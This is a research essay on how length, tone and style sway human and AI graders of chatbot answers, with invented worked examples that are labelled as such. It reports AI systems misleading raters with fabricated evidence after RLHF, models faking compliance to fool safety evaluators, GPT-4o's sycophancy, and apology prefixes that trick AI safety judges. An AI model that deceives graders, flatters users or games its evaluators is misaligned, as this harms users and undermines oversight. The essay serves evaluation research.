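The lists must record what the answer claims, whether or not it is true. If the original had given 72 hours, a faithful rewrite would also give 72 hours. The annotation rules in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) suit this task well. They were written for checking neutral sentences that an AI had drawn from persuasive texts. Annotators judge each sentence against the source text, ignoring outside knowledge. They reject a sentence if it invents a fact, omits a main fact so that the meaning changes, or presents somebody's claim as established. They also reject generalisations, such as "people fainted" when the source reports that one man fainted after a vaccination.

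Hedges need extra care because people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When Belem and colleagues had people judge which of two texts expressed more certainty, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a single checker's overall impression is a poor guide. It is better to ask two people separately whether each listed hedge still applies to the same claim. A check of overall tone should follow that experiment's procedure, with the texts in random order and no label on the original.

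Software can help find the rewrites that most need human attention. *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, uses the program AlignScore to measure whether one text factually supports another, and runs it in both directions. Checking the rewrite against the original should expose additions, and checking the original against the rewrite should expose omissions. The study repeats its checks after deleting hedges and "boosters" (words such as "clearly") from both versions, which shows how much of the difference comes from those words. A score averaged over a long answer can still be high when one essential "not" is missing, so it can't replace the lists.

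*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in different people's writing styles, and its researchers read the 60 rewrites per test that had changed a model's performance most. An organiser can likewise read the answers whose grades changed most after rewriting, since the rewriting may have damaged them. The researchers also had two AI models check whether each rewritten question still contained the information needed to answer it, and used the cases where the models disagreed to set error bars. With human grades, an organiser can similarly report the results with and without the doubtful rewrites.

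If a rewrite fails the check and nobody can repair it, the organiser has to remove the whole pair from both the original and the altered conditions, so that both contain the same questions. The organiser should also publish the failure rate for each system, because a rewriter that strips hedges will do more harm to a system that hedges often.

### Measuring accuracy and bias separately

To test whether removing a cue makes raters more accurate, the organiser needs pairs of answers in which only one has a confirmed error. For length, the error should be in the longer answer in half of the pairs and in the shorter one in the other half. Raters choose the more accurate answer in each pair. They are randomly assigned to see a given pair either as written or with the cues removed, and no rater sees the same pair twice.

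Each pair keeps its original labels after the answers are rewritten to similar lengths. The answer that used to be longer may still make more claims per sentence, so the test should check whether raters still favor it. Someone also has to confirm that the rewrite didn't fix the error in the incorrect answer. If it did, both answers are correct and the raters' choices no longer measure accuracy.

Let s be the share of correct choices when the error is in the shorter answer, and l the share when it is in the longer answer. Then:

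accuracy = (s + l) / 2

bias towards length = s − l

The following figures are invented.

| | Error in the shorter answer | Error in the longer answer | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues present | 84% | 60% | 72% | 24 points |
| Cues removed | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0 points |

With the cues present, raters choose the longer answer 62% of the time, although it is better in only half the pairs. Removing the cues eliminates this preference but raises overall accuracy by only two points, because accuracy rises by 14 points on pairs where the shorter answer is better and falls by 10 points on pairs where the longer answer is better.

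The Bradley–Terry model with a length term would predict a small gain. It sets the log-odds of a correct choice at d + b when the better answer is longer and d − b when it is shorter, where d is how well raters can tell good content from bad and b is how strongly length sways them. The invented figures of 84% and 60% correspond to d = 1.03 and b = 0.63. Setting b to zero while keeping d fixed gives 74%. If b had started out twice as large, raters would have been right 91% and 44% of the time, and removing it would have gained about six points. Even a large bias can therefore reduce average accuracy only slightly, as long as the better answer is longer about half the time.

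Real pairs may not be split evenly between those where the longer answer is better and those where the shorter one is. If the longer answer were better in 70% of an organiser's pairs, the same raters would be right 77% of the time with the cues and 74% without them. In this example, removing the cues lowers accuracy whenever the longer answer is better in more than about 58% of pairs. Length helps raters only until developers start padding weak answers, so an organiser who wants grades to withstand padding may accept slightly lower accuracy today. The organiser should report results for both an even split and the mix of pairs they expect to grade.

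A trial that reports only the bias could hide a serious loss of accuracy. If removing the cues had left raters right 66% of the time in both columns, the bias would still have vanished, but accuracy would have fallen by six points. That could easily happen if a rewriter made the sentence containing the error vaguer.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results show the two measures diverging, though for AI reward models rather than human raters. They retrained the models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always labeled the worse one. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing such answers fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of pairs on which a model disagreed with the human majority fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Both figures compare the models with human preferences, so neither measures factual accuracy.

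Detecting the change in accuracy also takes far more data than detecting the change in bias. With 1,000 independent votes in each condition, the invented trial would put the drop in bias at 24 points, give or take about 8, and the gain in accuracy at 2 points, give or take about 4. For an 80% chance of detecting each change, it would need about 200 votes per condition for bias and more than 7,000 for accuracy. A small trial can therefore show that blinding reduced bias but leave open whether it improved accuracy, and its organiser should report the interval for accuracy instead of writing that accuracy "did not change".

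### What the evidence on blinding allows

A limited search found no trial that gave human raters original and neutralised versions of the same AI answers and checked both sets of grades against known truth. The evidence on whether removing length and style makes human grading more accurate is indirect, and the question remains open.

The nearest experiments with people are in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a question with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, so the correct answers were known. In the experiments that varied the explanations, 179 people saw versions at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence.

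Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that cutting surplus length would remove a bias with little loss of accuracy. But participants judged one answer at a time. When graders compare two answers, extra confidence affects their choice only if one answer gets more of it. The explanations of quiz answers were also simpler than most of what chatbots write.

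A second result from Steyvers and colleagues is a reason to keep some style cues. Language models assign a probability to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanation to that probability, so that less likely answers sounded less certain, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging can therefore help people judge an answer, and rewriting everything in a uniformly neutral tone would remove it. People overestimated accuracy when they read the models' default explanations, so ordinary chatbot wording may carry much less of this information. An organiser can check this on a sample of answers with known errors. If the hedged claims are wrong more often than the confident ones, the hedges are informative and should stay.

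The 2025 evidence on restyling comes from AI judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models favour their own answers. They took the share of comparisons in which a model chose its own answer and subtracted the share in which a panel of other AI judges chose it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2 after another model rewrote both answers in an "attractive" style. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 after rewriting in a "humorous" style. Some of the preference therefore seems to depend on style, and Chen and colleagues suggest that content may explain part of the rest.

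This is weak support for neutral rewriting with human raters, because people have no answers of their own in the comparison and neither style was neutral. The difference between two overall percentages can also shrink without any individual verdict becoming more accurate. To show that the rewriting had preserved the content, the researchers plotted numerical representations of the texts, and the originals and rewrites largely overlapped. Such a plot can show that two texts are about the same things, but it probably wouldn't reveal a dropped caveat.

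### Helping raters to check the content

In the invented trial, raters still choose the wrong answer 26% of the time after every cue is removed, because they can't tell which answer contains the error. More time, reference material or expert knowledge might help them find it, but further blinding won't.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) indicates how badly raters can do without such help. Each rater read a question about a long passage, a model's answer and an argument for that answer, and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The 35 raters were experienced readers and earned twice as much for a correct decision. In a second task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run their own tests on it. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers produced before and after reinforcement learning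 from human feedback.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models' answers hardly became more correct, but they were better argued. The models invented more believable quotations and statistics and contradicted themselves less. A length limit might have removed some of this, but converting the answers to plain text would have left all of it. So would any rewrite that passed the fidelity check, because made-up evidence is part of an answer's content.

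Later work has undermined Wen and colleagues' explanation that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training with the Arena-based reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

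They did not repeat the human study. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about what normal training does to a model, but its raters did approve most of those wrong answers, partly because of the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they could look up a sentence or two and had to trust the rest of the argument.

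More time alone may not make grading more accurate. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) studied people checking factual claims, some with retrieved documents and some with AI explanations, and found almost no correlation (0.099) between time spent and accuracy. That doesn't show what a longer time limit would do, because people may spend longer on the claims they find hardest. But it does mean an organiser can't treat a long grading time as proof of a careful grade. Confidence is also a poor way to filter out wrong grades, because when people with these aids were wrong, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

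Time helps most when raters have something to check the answer against, such as the relevant page for a question about a document or a current guideline for a medical question. An AI-written explanation is a riskier aid because it can be convincing but wrong, which leaves the rater with two persuasive errors to resist. Raters who know the field already know some of the reference material. Most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions unaided, so they had little to judge by except how the explanation read.

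Asking raters to score criteria separately is the easiest aid to provide but the weakest for untrained raters, judging by the crowdworkers in the studies by Wu and Aji and by Hosking and colleagues. The question "is this accurate?" directs raters' attention to the facts but doesn't give them the knowledge to check those facts. It should help experts more, because they can answer it, though none of these experiments compares its effect on experts and untrained raters.

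We can use the model behind the invented trial to roughly compare aids with blinding. Suppose reference material doubled d, the raters' ability to tell good content from bad, but didn't change the effect of length on their grades.

| Invented condition | Error in the shorter answer | Error in the longer answer | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 84% | 60% | 72% | 24 points |
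| Cues removed | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0 points |
| Original answers with reference material | 94% | 81% | 87% | 13 points |
| Cues removed, with reference material | 89% | 89% | 89% | 0 points |

The aid raises accuracy far more than blinding does, and it nearly halves the bias, because raters who can see which answer is wrong rely less on length. The size of the effect depends entirely on the assumed doubling, which a real aid might not achieve. An organiser can test this by running these four conditions with their own raters, which also shows whether blinding adds anything once the aid is in place.

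Preparing a neutral version of an answer costs the same however many people grade it, but every rater who consults a guideline spends extra minutes on every answer. When hundreds of volunteers will vote on each pair, a project can afford to edit the answers carefully but not to pay every volunteer for time spent checking them. When three experts grade each answer for factual accuracy, the money is probably better spent on giving them the sources and the time to read them.

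## What safety graders lose, and gain, when cues are removed

Safety graders look for answers that could harm the user or someone else. If an answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the error remains after an editor rewrites the text in neutral prose, and a grader may be more likely to check the dose without the confident wording. But if the tone itself causes the harm, the edit removes the evidence, and the grader passes an answer that users will receive in its original form. Whether to remove cues therefore depends on which harms the organiser wants to catch.

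### Which unsafe behaviours each kind of blinding hides

| Unsafe behaviour | Where the evidence lies | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Mostly manner | Neutral rewriting |
| Emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for ending a chat | Mostly manner | Neutral rewriting |
| Encouraging dependence on the chatbot | Mostly manner, often over many turns | Neutral rewriting; grading one reply at a time |
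| Unwarranted certainty | Manner, compared with the facts | Neutral rewriting |
| A changed persona | Manner, compared across answers | Neutral rewriting; concealing which answers share a source |
| A wrong dose | Content | A rewriter that corrects it; a length limit that leaves it out |
| Dangerous instructions | Content | A rewriter that softens them; a length limit that leaves out steps |
| A warning buried in a long answer | Both | Shortening or rewriting |

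The categories aren't exact. If a chatbot tells a user, "You don't need to talk to your sister about this, you've got me," a faithful rewrite would keep the advice not to talk to the sister but probably drop the claim to be a friend. The grader would then see a questionable suggestion without the intimacy that makes it worrying.

When a response is more certain than it should be, a rewrite can't be both neutral and faithful. The fidelity check in the previous section requires every claim to stay as certain as it was, so the rewriter has to keep words like "definitely", and the text isn't neutral. Replacing them with milder words would remove the fault that the grader should be looking for.

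Users may never reach a warning buried in a long answer. For example, a 600-word answer about cleaning a bathroom might recommend two products and mention only near the end that mixing them is dangerous. If an editor cuts it to 80 words and keeps the warning, the warning becomes easy to see, and the grader will pass an answer that could have hurt somebody in its original form. If the editor drops the warning, the grader will blame the system for the editor's omission. Displaying answers as plain text can cause a similar error, because a warning that was in bold no longer stands out. Comparing only answers of similar length excludes very long answers that have no equally long rival, even though a warning is easiest to miss in those.

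Safety researchers already withhold the model's name from graders, but this hides very few of the cues. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on safety training, human reviewers saw anonymised answers side by side, scored each from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and ranked them for helpfulness. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators gave more than 82,000 harmfulness ratings without knowing which model had written each answer.

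A changed persona is the exception, because graders who don't know that two answers came from the same chatbot can't notice that it was reserved last month and affectionate this month. A lasting label such as "System 4" would let them notice the change, but it would also let earlier grades influence later ones, which fresh labels are meant to prevent.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognised as a possible risk to mental health.

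The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions, and in its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company looked at their ratings and usage. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy.

Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about the change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

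OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. A member of that team said the model had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. The two accounts are compatible if the discussion happened outside the formal tests, but the newspaper's version suggests that staff had already identified the problem by name. In both accounts, the warning came from people who were paying attention to the model's manner.

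Those testers would probably have found much less to worry about if they had read the same replies in neutral prose, though nobody ran that test. Some evidence would have survived the rewriting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a user who joked about opening a café for soggy cereal. The chatbot replied that the plan had potential, and a faithful rewrite would keep that verdict. But a single generous verdict looks like ordinary bad advice. Testers would need to read many conversations to see that the model approves of nearly everything, and the effusive wording makes this habit easier to notice.

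The case also shows that leaving the tone visible isn't enough to catch flattery. Ordinary users saw the same flattery as the experts, but they preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. User approval had probably helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B tests measured what users liked, and nobody had asked those users to look for flattery. Graders who are looking for flattery need to see the tone, but it may sway graders who are only choosing the reply they prefer.

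Some users complained loudly as soon as the update was public. Test users can favour an update on average even if a minority strongly objects, so an organiser should read the objections as well as count the votes.

Comparing two versions of a model can miss a flaw they share. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI returned to was also too sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged at the time. When both answers in a pair flatter the user, a preference between them is weak evidence of how much they flatter.

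OpenAI has since promised to treat personality, deception and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results are good and the only evidence is testers' judgement.

### What clinicians preferred and what they rated as safe

Experts may be better than ordinary users at putting safety first. The largest relevant study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 26,804 pairwise preferences from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. They compared answers from 13 language models across 76 specialties on MOOVE, a platform where clinicians assess AI answers to medical questions. The clinicians didn't know which model had written an answer, but they saw its length, layout and tone unchanged.

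Clinicians chose the better answer and also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (being factually correct and following current guidelines). Elhassan and colleagues count −1 or −2 as a failure because those scores indicate content that was unsafe or could mislead.

For 5,168 comparisons, the data included both a clinician's preference and the same clinician's ratings of both answers. The next table shows how the preferred answer scored relative to the rejected one. The paper reports the last column and the sum of the last two columns, and the other columns follow by subtraction.

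| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Rated the same | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

In 46.0% of comparisons, the preferred answer was no better on harmlessness than the other answer, and in 19.8% it was no better on any of the available criteria. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

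The 46.0% is easy to misread because most of it consists of ties. If two answers are equally harmless, a clinician has to choose on some other ground, and there is nothing wrong with that. When the harmlessness ratings differed, the clinicians preferred the answer they had rated more harmless about 93% of the time. The stronger objection to a preference ranking is that a large share of its votes contain no information about harm, so a model can rise by winning comparisons in which both answers are equally safe or equally dangerous.

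The 93% may also be too high. The same clinician gave both the preference and the ratings, and may have rated an answer as safer because they liked it. Hosking and colleagues found this kind of effect among crowdworkers, who marked more factual errors in answers that were merely irrelevant. Ratings from a second clinician who hadn't seen the first one's choice would be better evidence, though clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about most other criteria.

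Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of the answers best predicted the clinicians' choices. They used McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the features) / (log-likelihood without them)

It is 0 if the features predict the choices no better than a coin toss, and it approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect.

| Features used to predict the choice | Pseudo-R² |
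|---|---|
| Rated accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, rated clarity and rated completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing, or referring the case to further care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The researchers call the second group the surface signal, and it predicts preferences slightly better than the safety ratings do. Among the six sets of comparisons they list separately, its lead was widest in urology and narrowest in internal medicine. But only length is a surface cue as the term is used here. Clarity can affect whether a reader follows the advice correctly, and completeness is partly a matter of safety, since an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and dangerous. The paper gives no separate figure for length, so the result doesn't show that clinicians preferred answers for their presentation.

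The two groups also overlap heavily. Their separate figures add up to more than 1, but the two groups and the refusal features together reach only 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the figure by about 0.18, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by about 0.14. The surface group's 0.588 and the safety group's 0.551 are best treated as a tie, because the surface group has three features and the safety group has two, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the gap.

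Cautious answers were rare in the MOOVE data, so they couldn't explain many choices, however strongly clinicians reacted to them. We therefore can't conclude from the near-zero figure for refusals and referrals that clinicians don't penalise caution.

Comparing whole models is harder, because they didn't all answer the same questions. Some had to interpret heart tracings, a task on which nearly 90% of responses failed on accuracy or harmlessness, so a model that handled many of these would look less safe than one that handled none. The most popular model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for the second most popular, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 models in the published table, however, the correlation between popularity and the harmlessness failure rate is close to zero (about −0.06). One of the paper's charts shows a much stronger correlation, which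 the numbers in the table don't reproduce.

### Length as a warning

The MOOVE results complicate the case for hiding length from graders. Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers, but long answers failed more often on harmlessness (49.7% of ratings, versus 22.6% for short answers) and accuracy (49.6% versus 24.1%). Graders may therefore favor an answer for its length, but careful graders may also use length as a sign that there is more to check.

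Harder questions may get longer answers. When the researchers divided the data by the length of the clinical case instead, the harmlessness failure rate was 36.9% for long cases and 22.0% for short ones. If difficulty explains most of the difference between long and short answers, length won't help a grader choose between two answers to the same question, though it could still help an organiser decide which questions need an expert. The paper doesn't compare failure rates within pairs of answers, which would test this directly.

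These percentages are also hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models. None of the 12 models in the table failed on harmlessness in more than 18.0% of ratings, yet the lowest failure rate in either analysis of length is 22.0%. The table omits one of the 13 models, but that model alone is unlikely to explain the gap, so the analyses probably used different ratings or counted them differently. The direction of the length result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

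Still, it is a reason to check further before applying the Arena's length correction to safety ratings. If a system's long answers create more opportunities for harm, subtracting the average effect of length would hide some of its failures. The correction makes sense for votes that length may have swayed, but a count of dangerous answers should normally be left uncorrected, with separate figures for easy and hard questions.

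Elhassan and colleagues propose a different correction. If a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, their method reverses the vote and refits the Bradley–Terry model. This would affect at most about 6% of votes in the 5,168 comparisons, and they report that it changed the order of the models, moving several of the more conservative ones up. Graders still see every cue, and the method can't correct for a harm that the clinician didn't notice. It also leaves all ties unchanged.

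### When manner misleads a safety grader

The argument for removing cues is that the way an answer is written can make a dangerous answer look safe or a harmless one look dangerous. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes harmless answers that look dangerous. Some models respond to a harmful request with an answer that sounds compliant but is deliberately flawed, so it is useless. All the AI judges in the study that assessed only the text mistook such answers for harmful ones. More capable models also wrote more convincing fakes.

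The researchers argue, with an example, that people without specialist knowledge couldn't tell the difference either. If so, a human grader would also report a dangerous failure when the user had received nothing usable. Neutral rewriting would remove a menacing or knowing tone but keep the invented technical detail, which is probably what convinces the grader. An expert could check that detail. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity rather than its text, and these could reliably detect the deception.

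Apologies can cause the opposite mistake. AI systems often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology usually accompanies a safe answer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apologetic refusal to the start of answers, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 AI judges which version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, because any harmful content was still there. Most judges favoured the apologetic version, by margins of up to 98 percentage points.

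In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, enough to alter a safety ranking. Making answers wordier without changing their meaning had an effect of less than 2.5 points for every judge. Length, the cue that matters most in votes on general quality, therefore hardly mattered here, and shortening every answer for an AI safety judge may do a lot of damage while removing little bias.

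These judges were all models from 2024 or earlier, but Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026, also titled *Style Over Substance*, after Wu and Aji's paper) found similar weaknesses in some later judges. They added fixed sentences before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies and recorded how often eight automatic judges changed a correct verdict. Putting a short refusal before a harmful reply made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the judges built for content moderation, Llama Guard 4 was vulnerable to a different sentence, but none of the sentences affected gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

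Neutral rewriting might not have prevented most of these mistakes, because a faithful rewrite would remove a sentence's tone but keep its claims. Sentences that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, compared with 6.2% for sentences that also made a claim, such as "I can't help with that". Changing the judge's instructions worked much better. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content, the 19.9% fell to 1.7%, with every cue still in place.

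Added cues sometimes helped, too. Llama Guard 4 missed 16 harmful replies but correctly marked them as unsafe when they ended with a warning, added only as a cue, that accurately described the information as dangerous.

None of this shows that people make the same mistakes. The nearest human evidence is the tone experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. An apology followed by dangerous instructions is a much cruder trick, and a person who reads to the end should notice it, though a tired grader who stops after the first sentence may not.

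### Do people catch more unsafe answers without the cues?

A limited search found no trial in which human safety graders judged the same AI answers with and without surface cues. The search covered preprints from 2025 onwards and left out the medical literature, so such a trial may exist. For now, we don't know how many unsafe answers removing the cues helps graders catch, or how many it makes them miss.

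The closest evidence is a small check in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). A language model rewrote 100 answers, half of them harmful, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the originals for 100% of the lists, 99% of the news reports and 100% of the stories. When the harmful answers were rewritten as stories, the share that AI judges missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's judge and from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, but fell slightly for LLaMA Guard 3.

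This suggests that people can recognise blatant harm in any of these styles. If so, blinding would help them little with such material, because the style wasn't misleading them, and it probably wouldn't hurt much either. But a list or a story isn't neutral text, and the answers came from a collection about requests for plainly harmful content. The test didn't include flattery or emotional pressure, where a rewrite would do the most damage. The sample was also small, with 50 harmful answers in each style, so a grader who misses 5% of such answers on average could quite easily miss none of the 50.

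Zhou and colleagues also used two human graders, one of them a co-author, to check whether the added sentences had changed the content of 145 sampled replies. The graders found the content intact in every reply. The researchers didn't test whether the added sentences changed people's verdicts.

There is slightly better evidence that rewriting can damage a safety signal. For *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset about indirect expressions of self-harm risk, language models rewrote forum posts as messages someone might send to a counsellor or type into a search box. After automatic quality checks, two of the researchers reviewed 270 of the rewrites and estimated that 10.1% did not preserve the original's severity (95% interval 6.3% to 14.4%). The reviewers often disagreed about which rewrites had failed, so the exact rate is doubtful.

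These were users' messages, and the rewriters weren't trying to make them neutral. The result still matters to anyone who edits whole conversations before grading, because a cheerful reply may be acceptable after a complaint about a bad day but dangerous after a hint at suicide. If the rewriter weakens the hint, the grader can no longer tell that the reply was unsafe. Editing only the chatbot's replies is safer than editing both sides.

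Whoever runs the missing trial should report each kind of harm separately. In this invented example, graders judge 1,000 answers, of which 50 are unsafe in content, 50 are unsafe in manner and 900 are safe.

| | Original text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content caught | 30 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Unsafe manner caught | 20 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Safe answers wrongly marked unsafe | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
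| All answers judged correctly | 86.0% | 89.5% |

Neutral text makes the graders more accurate overall, mainly because they raise fewer false alarms. They also catch more wrong doses and dangerous instructions. But they catch only 40 of the 100 unsafe answers instead of 50, because they now miss nearly all the manipulative ones. If a trial reported only overall accuracy, or included only content errors, neutral text would look better and readers would not see this loss.

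## Setting up a grading exercise with a blinded and an unblinded stage

An organiser can get the benefit of neutral text and still catch unsafe manner by asking raters to grade every answer twice, first with the cues removed and then as the system wrote it. In the invented trial at the end of the previous section, raters who did both readings would have caught at least 56 of the 100 unsafe answers (36 for their content and 20 for their manner), compared with 50 from the original alone and 40 from neutral text alone. They would also have wrongly flagged between 90 and 135 of the 900 safe answers, depending on how many they flagged in both readings.

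### Deciding what the grade is for

The organiser should first write down what each grade is meant to measure, because that determines which cues are irrelevant. Raters judging whether an answer is correct need its hedges, which are part of its claims, but not its layout, friendliness or source. If the aim is to find out whether people like an answer, the organiser should hide only the system's name and other people's votes, because no user will receive the stripped text. Raters judging whether an answer is safe to send need everything except the system's name and other people's grades.

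Graders use the two-stage procedure to judge correctness and safety. Preference votes should come from other people, because someone who has just spent five minutes checking an answer for mistakes no longer reads it as an ordinary user would.

### What raters do at each stage

In the first stage, raters see the prompt, any reference material, and a blinded answer that has already passed the fidelity check. They mark each claim as right, wrong or impossible to check, then give a content grade. The software saves the grade and blocks further edits.

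Every rater should finish the blinded stage before seeing any of the original answers. Raters who alternated between the two versions would soon learn that the system calling itself Sam tends to open with a verdict and then a number, and they would recognise that pattern in the next blinded answer.

In the second stage, raters see the original answer with its layout and the conversation around it. They rate how much harm the answer could do, then separately rate each aspect of its manner that worries the organiser, such as flattery, emotional pressure or passing for a person. They can use a free-text box for anything the form doesn't cover.

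Some raters will now want to change their content grade. They should enter the new grade beside the old one and give a reason, which the organiser should use to decide how to treat the new grade.

| Reason for the change | What the organiser does |
|---|---|
| The blinded version had lost or altered a claim | Repairs it and gives it to a new rater |
| The rater had misread the answer | Accepts the new grade if another rater confirms the slip from the blinded version |
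| The same claims now seem more or less convincing | Keeps the first grade and counts the change as an effect of the cues |

If raters want to change 60 of 1,000 grades for the reason in the last row, and 48 of those changes are upward, the original manner is making answers look better than their claims deserve. The true effect may be larger, because raters who know the software logs every change may be reluctant to make one.

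### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic science has a precedent for locking in one judgement before revealing more information. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from the crime scene, often smudged or incomplete, with a clean print from a suspect. If examiners have already seen the suspect's print, they may start to find its features in the smudges. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a mark from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to an account quoted in *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory then emphasised a linear method more, in which examiners analyse the mark before seeing the print, partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

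Dror and colleagues (2015), in *Letter to the Editor*, set out a method called "linear sequential unmasking". The examiner studies the crime-scene mark alone and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print and comparing the two. The method limits how examiners can later revise their first analysis, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* says that they should document any changes.

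*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the idea to expert decisions in general, because the order in which experts see information can change their decision. Experts begin with the evidence itself, then take in other information in an order that depends on its biasing power, objectivity and relevance (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*). A detective, for example, would watch camera footage before reading eyewitness testimony. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) summarises a tool that helps laboratories apply the method to casework.

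An organiser can sort the information about an AI answer in the same way. For the freezer answer, official guidance on frozen food is relevant and fairly objective, so raters should have it from the start. Sam's congratulations don't affect whether 48 hours is right, but they matter to a rating of manner, so raters can see them in the second stage. The company's name is irrelevant to both grades and could bias them, so the organiser hides it until raters have submitted all their grades.

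Good evidence shows that context sways forensic examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines, though it calls research on contextual bias "still in its infancy".

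These results are better evidence of the problem than evidence that the sequence fixes it. Examiners may change some judgements on a second look even without new context, so part of the 17% could be ordinary inconsistency. To show that the sequence helps, researchers would need to compare the error rates of examiners who do and don't follow it, using prints whose true source is known.

Critics of withholding context argue that context makes decisions more accurate, since a match is more likely if the suspect has confessed. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* answers with a model by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. A jury also counts a confession twice if it hears about both the confession and a match that the confession helped to produce. Similarly,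 a confident tone counts twice if it raises an answer's content grade and the organiser then adds a mark for manner.

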